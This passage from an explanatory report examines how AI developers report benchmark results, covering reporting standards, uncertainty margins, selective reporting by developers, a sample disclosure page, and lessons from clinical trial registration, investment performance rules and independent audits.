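| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of a benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
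| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader can trace an aggregate back to the scores behind it only if someone has published those scores. Dhar and colleagues found that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had reported safety as a single average of 80.6 across six datasets. The model could have scored 95 on five of them and only 8.6 on the sixth. A reader couldn't detect such a low score from the average alone, however well a website organized the results.

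Evaluation Cards also has four signals to help readers judge a result:

| Signal | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings for repeating the test are available | Covers only a few settings |
| Completeness | How much of the expected documentation exists | Measures quantity, not quality |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score | Relies on testers to describe their relationship to the developer |
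| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or testers disagree | Ignores the effect of chance on small tests |

The EvalEval Coalition, a research group, runs a site that shows researchers the missing settings in detail and gives other readers plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The site gives no overall grades, and anyone can report a wrong or missing number.

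### What do the other formats add?

EvalCards is a different format with a similar name. Dhar and colleagues based it on a review of 68 papers, and each short card covers one model. Developers have to list the languages they tested, which can be far fewer than the languages they trained the model on. In its launch post for the Qwen3 models, Alibaba mentioned training in 119 languages, but the researchers identified only 63 in the tests of one of the models.

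Dhar and colleagues also want developers to link to outside risk assessments and explain how people can challenge a result, with deadlines for a reply. But their draft card has no space for the number of tasks or a confidence interval. When they filled it in for OLMo 2, the safety section contained only the 80.6. They describe the card as a starting point that needs testing with users.

Florian Bordes and colleagues proposed Eval Factsheets in 2025 to document tests rather than models. Each factsheet covers who made the test, what it measures and how it works. The factsheets would be most useful for private tests, whose questions outsiders can't see.

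*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends disclosing who the testers were, who paid them, how much time they had and what access they had to the model. These details matter when a low score is used as evidence of safety, because a team with three days may miss a dangerous skill that it would have found in three months.

The researchers looked for these details in 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025. Seven included some information about the testers' access or resources. Only three had any information about how the company chose its testers or about the testers' contracts and conflicts of interest, and most of it concerned the people hired to provide human scores. None specified when its results would be out of date.

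### Government guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft asks testers to measure uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual tasks.

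The comment period ended in March. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still cited the draft. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies in nine countries and the EU.

NIST's draft separates two sources of uncertainty. A model may give a different answer the next time it sees a task, and a different set of tasks might be easier or harder. If a benchmark has n tasks and the model attempts each one k times, the margin of error is:

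margin = 1.96 × √(B/n + W/(nk))

B measures how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. Here are two invented models that both score 70% on 100 tasks:

| Model | Margin after one run | Margin after five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 70 tasks | 9.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 9.0 points | 4.0 points |

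Running the evaluation five times makes the second model's score more precise, but not the first model's. The first model would score exactly 70% every time, so a developer that looked only at the variation between runs would report a margin of error of zero. The model could still score several points higher or lower on 100 new tasks. A confidence interval can therefore mislead if the developer doesn't say which kind of uncertainty it covers.

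The difference between the two models also matters to customers, who could learn which tasks not to give the first model but couldn't predict the second one's failures. The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, although five runs cost about five times as much as one.

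NIST published a more technical report on uncertainty, AI 800-3, in February 2026. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model that can estimate each task's difficulty, and they applied it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. NIST says this approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

Testers often try several prompts and settings, then report the best score. The international guide is one of the few standards that address this form of selection. It tells testers to experiment on one set of tasks and report results from another, and calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for experiments and the rest for the final score.

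Keeping separate tasks for the final score removes the advantage of a lucky setting but makes the final test smaller. If a tester keeps 50 of 200 tasks for the final score, the margin of error for a model that scores 80% doubles from 5.5 to 11.1 points. The guide notes that testers with many tasks can use a smaller share for experiments.

### Which failures would each standard catch?

In this table, "yes" means that readers would learn the missing fact from a report that fully followed the standard. "Partly" means that they would find a clue to the fact or learn it only in some cases.

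| Failure | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | EvalCards | International guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best of several versions | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Dropping tasks | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Averaging away a weak category | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Comparing models under unequal conditions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Leaving out the margin of error | Yes | No | No | Yes |
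| Drawing a conclusion without a threshold | Yes | No | No | No |

STREAM catches the most, but it doesn't require separate results for each category, which Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2019. It is also stricter about comparisons with people than about comparisons with rival models. The international guide leaves out thresholds because it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

All four standards are weak on the first failure. STREAM and the international guide require testers to name the version they tested, which would help readers notice a case like Meta's special Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena. Evaluation Cards might reveal the problem if someone else tested the released version and got a much lower score. But none of the four requires a developer to say how many versions it tried. A developer could test ten equally good versions, publish only the highest score and probably still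 comply with all four standards. To catch this, outsiders would need a record of the developer's plans from before the test.

Evaluation Cards and EvalCards look weak in the table partly because they are meant to help people find and compare scores for any kind of benchmark, whereas STREAM version 1 covers only a narrow group of safety tests.

### Do developers use these standards?

There is little evidence that reporting standards change what developers disclose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes much of the information specified in STREAM, such as thresholds based on expert scores, but OpenAI may have included it for reasons unrelated to STREAM.

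Evaluation Cards has a field showing whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, which depends entirely on developers volunteering the information. When Reuel and colleagues analyzed 635 benchmarks, the field was empty for all of them. The site was new, so this may change.

Individual companies don't always follow a consistent format either. Staufer and colleagues rated four Google DeepMind documents from 2024 on how thoroughly they reported the details that belong in an audit card, and the scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2. Companies also faced little outside pressure to disclose some of these details. Of 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents, only two called for information about testers' access and resources.

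### Objections and replies

Detailed reporting takes time, and developers often write their reports under pressure to release a model. But McCaslin and colleagues argue that most of STREAM covers facts a careful tester already knows, and that developers can address many of its criteria in a few sentences. They also provide a three-page template.

However, the tests themselves can be expensive. In one of STREAM's invented examples, paying 15 experts $200 an hour each for up to eight hours could cost $24,000 before bonuses. A developer that can't afford this can explain why and use another comparison. Staufer and colleagues concede that the extra work of detailed reporting may be hardest on small organizations.

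STREAM accepts an independent body's assurance in place of details that could help an attacker. It hides almost all of the answer to its sample question about modifying a pathogen, but states that the question is about average difficulty for the test, so readers still learn roughly how demanding the test is.

The international guide suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of contamination, but NIST's draft encourages testers to release transcripts, which may contain both. A developer could publish one example, remove that question from future tests, and show the full transcripts to outside reviewers in confidence. A 100-question test would then lose only one question.

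A company might also treat a standard as a list of boxes to tick. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether it says that someone independently checked the answers. Five people tried a late draft on two real reports, and the researchers used their feedback to clarify the wording. A company could still advertise a high STREAM score as proof that its model is safe, although the researchers warn against this.

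Finally, people may not read longer reports. System cards are already long, and STREAM could make them longer by requiring all the information in one document. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level. A one-page summary would help, but only if it includes the facts that could change a reader's conclusion.

### A one-page disclosure

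Suppose a developer tests a new model on repairing software bugs. If it gave its own model three attempts at each bug and the closest rival only one, it could accurately advertise that its model "repairs 88% of bugs, compared with 79% for its closest rival". It could instead publish the following page about the same test. All the details are invented.

The model's headline figure is 81% of bugs repaired in one attempt (324 of 400; 95% confidence interval 77% to 85%). Its closest rival repaired 79% under the same conditions, a difference too small to show which model is better.

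| Type of bug | Repaired in one attempt | Repaired in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 144 of 160 (90%) | 131 of 160 (82%) |
| Java | 102 of 120 (85%) | 91 of 120 (76%) |
| C++ | 60 of 80 (75%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Databases | 18 of 40 (45%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| All bugs | 324 of 400 (81%) | 288 of 400 (72%) |

| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model needs human supervision. Before the test, the developer decided to recommend unsupervised use only for types of bug that the model repaired at least 90% of the time in all three attempts. No type met this threshold. |
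| Version | The version on sale. The developer chose it from four candidates by testing them on 200 other bugs. |
| Settings | Default effort, with the same tools and a 30-minute limit for both models. The full prompts are in the technical report. |
| Comparison with rival | The new model leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. With three attempts at each bug, the new model repaired 88% at least once and the rival repaired 87%. |
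| Human baseline | Six professional programmers, with an hour for each bug, repaired 44 of 50 randomly chosen bugs (88%, with a margin of error of about 9 points). |
| Missing tasks | The developer left out 12 of the original 412 bugs because the reference repairs didn't work. On all 412, the model would have scored between 78.6% and 81.6%. |
| Training data | The developer found 3 of the 400 bugs in the model's training data. The model repaired all three. Without them, it would have scored 80.9%. |
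| Other tests | The developer ran five coding tests, and the rival won two. All the results are in the technical report. |
| Testers | The developer's own staff. An outside firm, paid by the developer, checked the records of every run. |
| Corrections | Anyone can challenge a result through the developer's website and will receive a reply within 30 days. |

A company that mostly needs database repairs would learn from this page that the model fails at more than half of them. It could not have learned that from the advertised 88% or the fairer 81%.

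## How have medicine and finance curbed selective reporting?

AI reporting checklists mostly cover the tests a developer chooses to publish, so readers rarely learn what was left out. Drug companies and investment managers once had similar freedom to look at all their results and publish only the best. Regulators, journals and professional bodies have since limited that freedom, and their experience is some guide to what might work for AI.

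### Trial registration

A drug company used to be able to run several trials and publish only the successful ones. Erick Turner and colleagues measured the effect in 2008 by comparing journal articles on antidepressants with the FDA's records. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 were written up as if they were positive, and three were reported as failures. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded (48 of 51), when the true figure was 51% (38 of 74).

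To prevent this, researchers now enter a trial in a public register before it starts and name its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. This makes it easier to spot a claim like InterMune's, which relied on a subgroup chosen after the results were known. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Registration spread after leading journals announced they would reject unregistered trials begun after July 1, 2005.

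Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute:

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

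Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

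But a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

The earlier and later trials also measured different things. According to the paper's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used indirect signs of health, such as blood pressure or narrowed arteries, as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Benefits are often easier to show on such measures. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the share of trials showing a benefit also fell among those that counted deaths or illnesses, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

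Evidence from cancer drug trials is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials favored the new drug as often as unregistered ones. One possible reason is that companies registered the trials they expected to go well. Many researchers also register late. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* found that researchers had registered only about 59% of trials in advance.

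### CONSORT and switched outcomes

A register helps only if someone compares it with the published article. The CONSORT checklist for trial reports, first published in 1996, calls for a definition of every outcome the researchers planned to measure and an explanation of any later changes. Hundreds of journals endorse it.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether five leading medical journals enforced it. They compared all 67 trial articles that the journals published over six weeks in 2015 with the trials' earlier protocols or register entries. They counted a change as correct reporting if the trial's researchers had declared it.

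Fifty-eight of the 67 articles (87%) broke the guidelines. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The 87% includes articles with only minor discrepancies, but in 13 of the trials (19%), researchers failed to report at least one planned primary outcome.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Registration had made it possible to find the switched outcomes, but most of the journals' readers never heard about them.

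### Fair balance in drug advertising

An ad can mention a drug's risks where few people will notice them, and registration does little to prevent this. FDA rules require prescription drug ads to strike a "fair balance" between benefits and risks. The risks must be about as prominent and readable as the benefits, judged by layout, headlines and type size. Since November 2024, television ads have also had to present the main risks in speech and on-screen text at the same time, without distracting sounds or images.

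The FDA can act against ads that break these rules. In 2009, Bayer agreed to spend $20 million on corrective advertising for its contraceptive pill Yaz. Regulators had objected that earlier commercials overstated the benefits and drew attention away from the risks.

The rules have not made drug advertising reliable. Adrienne Faerber and David Kreling examined television drug ads in 2014 and judged more than half of the main claims potentially misleading. Their sample included over-the-counter drugs, which the fair balance rule does not cover.

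### Investment composites

An investment manager with many clients can attract more by advertising its best account. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code that dates from 1999, prevent this by requiring a composite, which is the combined return of all accounts with the same strategy. Suppose a firm manages five accounts of equal size in the same way, and the client with the worst one leaves at the end of the year:

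| Accounts included | Advertised return |
|---|---|
| Best account (18%) | 18% |
| The four remaining accounts (18%, 9%, 6% and 2%) | 8.75% |
| All five, including the closed account (−10%) | 5% |

Under GIPS, the firm must report 5%. It can't remove the closed account from its history or move accounts between composites to improve a result. It must also follow the standards across the whole firm, not just for its most successful strategy.

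Although the code is voluntary, a firm can break the law by falsely claiming to follow it. ZPR Investment Management claimed compliance in magazine ads but left out recent returns required by GIPS, which would have shown it trailing its benchmark. The SEC found this fraudulent, and a federal appeals court upheld most of its findings in 2017.

It is hard to measure how much GIPS has reduced cherry-picking. Firms choose whether to comply, so those that do may have been more honest to begin with.

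### Performance advertising and adjusted profits

The SEC requires investment advisers that advertise returns before fees to show returns after fees at least as prominently. For most products, they must also show results over one, five and ten years, which stops them from showing only a good period.

In 2023, the SEC brought its first case under the current version of these rules, against Titan Global Capital Management. Titan had advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy, based on its first three weeks. A 21.2% gain in three weeks is enough to produce that figure, because repeating it for a year would multiply the money by 28 (1.212 to the power of 52/3). Titan paid more than $1 million to settle.

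Companies can also make their profits look better by leaving out costs they consider unusual. Since 2003, the SEC has required a company that reports adjusted figures in a filing or earnings release to show the closest standard accounting figure at least as prominently. The company must also explain the difference between the two. In 2018, the security company ADT paid $100,000 to settle a case over earnings releases that gave adjusted figures more prominence than the standard ones.

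Some evidence suggests that the SEC's intervention helped. Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay found in 2008 that the costs companies excluded had become less likely to recur, as one would expect if they were truly unusual. But some companies seemed to have started labeling ordinary costs as one-time "special items", which they could still exclude.

### What would these rules look like for AI?

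| Rule in medicine or finance | Equivalent for AI | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Register planned tests, settings and thresholds | Draft protocols and a few research trials |
| Primary outcomes and standard time periods | Report a fixed core set of tests | No agreed set |
| Investment composites | Count every version tested | Proposed for Chatbot Arena but not adopted |
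| Fair balance and equal prominence | Show unfavorable results beside the headline figure | No general rule |
| Financial audit | Let outsiders inspect the full record of tests | Voluntary pledges and the first state laws |

### Registering AI tests in advance

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a six-phase process for AI evaluations. Before collecting data, testers file a time-stamped plan that states what they want to learn, which tests they will use and how they will analyze the results. They can depart from the plan later if they explain why, and if it is sensitive, they can limit access to a trusted outsider. The paper illustrates the process with five existing studies and an invented one, so it is unclear whether developers would follow it under the pressure of a launch.

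STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' checklist for chemical and biological tests, also encourages registration. To get full credit on one criterion, a developer must say whether it registered in advance which results would change its conclusion.

A few research teams have already preregistered AI studies. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), an audit of how people report AI tests, tested three preregistered predictions, and only one was supported. The researchers had expected system cards to state how much effort went into elicitation more often than benchmark papers do. System cards did so 21 percentage points less often, although this estimate rests on few organizations. Without the registered prediction, readers would not have known that the result surprised the researchers.

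Registration also lets readers see when researchers did less than they planned. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, lists its departures from its plan in a table. The researchers had promised a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but completed it for only 245 of 3,600. They also skipped a registered check on their scoring. These departures weaken the results, but readers can take them into account.

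A tester could cheat by running a test before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a way to prevent this in studies that use AI as a measuring tool. Researchers would register their method, then run it with the first suitable model released afterward, which they could not have tried in advance.

To test the idea, they used 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. When a combination produced a false finding with one model, it did not produce one with the next model about 73% of the time. The researchers then followed their own protocol, using the first eligible model released after registration. Seven combinations had produced false findings with the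 previous model, and six of these did not with the new one. Seven cases are too few to measure the benefit well, and the 95% confidence interval for the share that stopped producing false findings runs from 42% to almost 100%.

A developer can't wait for its next model before making claims about the current one. But it could choose its prompts, scaffold and scoring using an older model, register them, and then run the test once on the current model.

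Developers may not want to reveal their plans to rivals. They could instead publish a hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the plan, and reveal the plan itself later. A project seeking funds on Manifund aims to build tools for such commitments. A developer could still file ten different plans and reveal only the most convenient, so the register would have to show how many plans each developer had filed.

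Adoption of preregistration is low so far. Reuel and colleagues' database had no preregistration links for any of its 635 benchmarks, although it would miss plans that nobody had entered. Someone would also have to check the plans against the results, which took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per clinical trial. At that rate, checking the 139 model releases that Baack and colleagues studied would take roughly 140 to 970 hours, and probably more because each release can include dozens of tests.

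### Core tests, rejected versions and equal prominence

A fixed core set of tests would limit a developer's choice of which results to feature. If two models are equally good, either developer has only a 50% chance of winning on a test named beforehand, but can almost always find a win by choosing from many tests after seeing the results.

The main difficulty is that AI tests become less useful over time. Top scores on SWE-bench Verified, for example, are now close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart. Developers would also have more reason to train for the tests in the set. An independent body could replace some of the tests each year and ask developers to report results on both the old and new tests during the changeover, so that readers could still follow the trend.

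Investment composites are an imperfect guide to reporting results from multiple versions of an AI model. Clients own the accounts in a composite, so the combined return describes what they received. Customers don't buy a developer's rejected prototypes, so averaging the prototypes' scores would tell them little about the model on sale. The developer would inform them better by stating how many versions it tested and then testing the winner on new tasks. For Llama 4, Meta would have had to disclose the 27 versions it tried on Chatbot Arena. The composite rule applies more directly to repeated runs of the released model, because customers will get its bad runs as well as its good ones.

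Giving two figures equal prominence would take little effort when a developer already has both. OpenAI could have put the 39.0% on newer ExploitBench flaws beside the 100% in the opening paragraph of its GPT-6 Astra launch post. But the SEC's rule works because accounting standards define the figure that companies must show. Few AI benchmarks have official settings, so a developer could present a flattering result as the standard one. A similar rule for AI would therefore work best for a core set of tests with fixed settings.

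### Outside audit

Only someone with access to the full record of test runs can tell whether a developer left one out. In finance, outside auditors do this kind of checking, but they are usually paid by the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to please those companies. Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

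An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that pollution auditors report more accurately when they are independent of the factories they audit. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

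*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar safeguards for AI, including disclosure of financial ties and a body to oversee auditors. It also defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the fourth, and the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper. An auditor may therefore be unable to guarantee that a developer has hidden no test results.

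In January 2026, the lead author, Miles Brundage, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as mainly a research institute, though it plans some pilot audits.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised in a White House accord in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have now agreed to hire auditors by December 31. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits.

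Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California is creating standards and a register for AI auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to license them. These measures focus on safety and legal compliance, so auditors might never examine a misleading table of coding scores.

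People also disagree about how auditors should work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects that decisions about what to remove will be political and commercial.

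### How far does the comparison hold?

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but AI models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that its conclusions expire when their main assumptions no longer hold. To guard against unannounced changes, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used software that checked the model's version after every request and stopped if the version had changed.

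Registration is also a heavier burden for AI developers because they work faster. A large drug trial can last years, so a week of extra planning hardly matters, whereas an AI developer may have only days between finishing a model and launching it. Carro and colleagues accept that their process could do more harm than good on very short timelines. A developer could instead register one standing plan for all its releases, much as an investment firm defines a composite once and keeps using it.

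The lack of a regulator is a more serious difference. The FDA reviews trial data before a new drug goes on sale, and journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials. Most AI releases need no approval, and developers can publish launch posts on their own websites. Large customers, insurers and leaderboards might partly make up for this by refusing to rely on unregistered results, but the journals in COMPare had similar power and often didn't use it.

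Many AI results are easier to check than drug trial results. Repeating a drug trial with thousands of patients takes years, while outsiders can rerun many public benchmarks within days, as Epoch AI did with GPQA Diamond. Registration and audits would therefore help most with tests that outsiders can't repeat, such as private safety tests and long tasks that depend on a developer's own tools.
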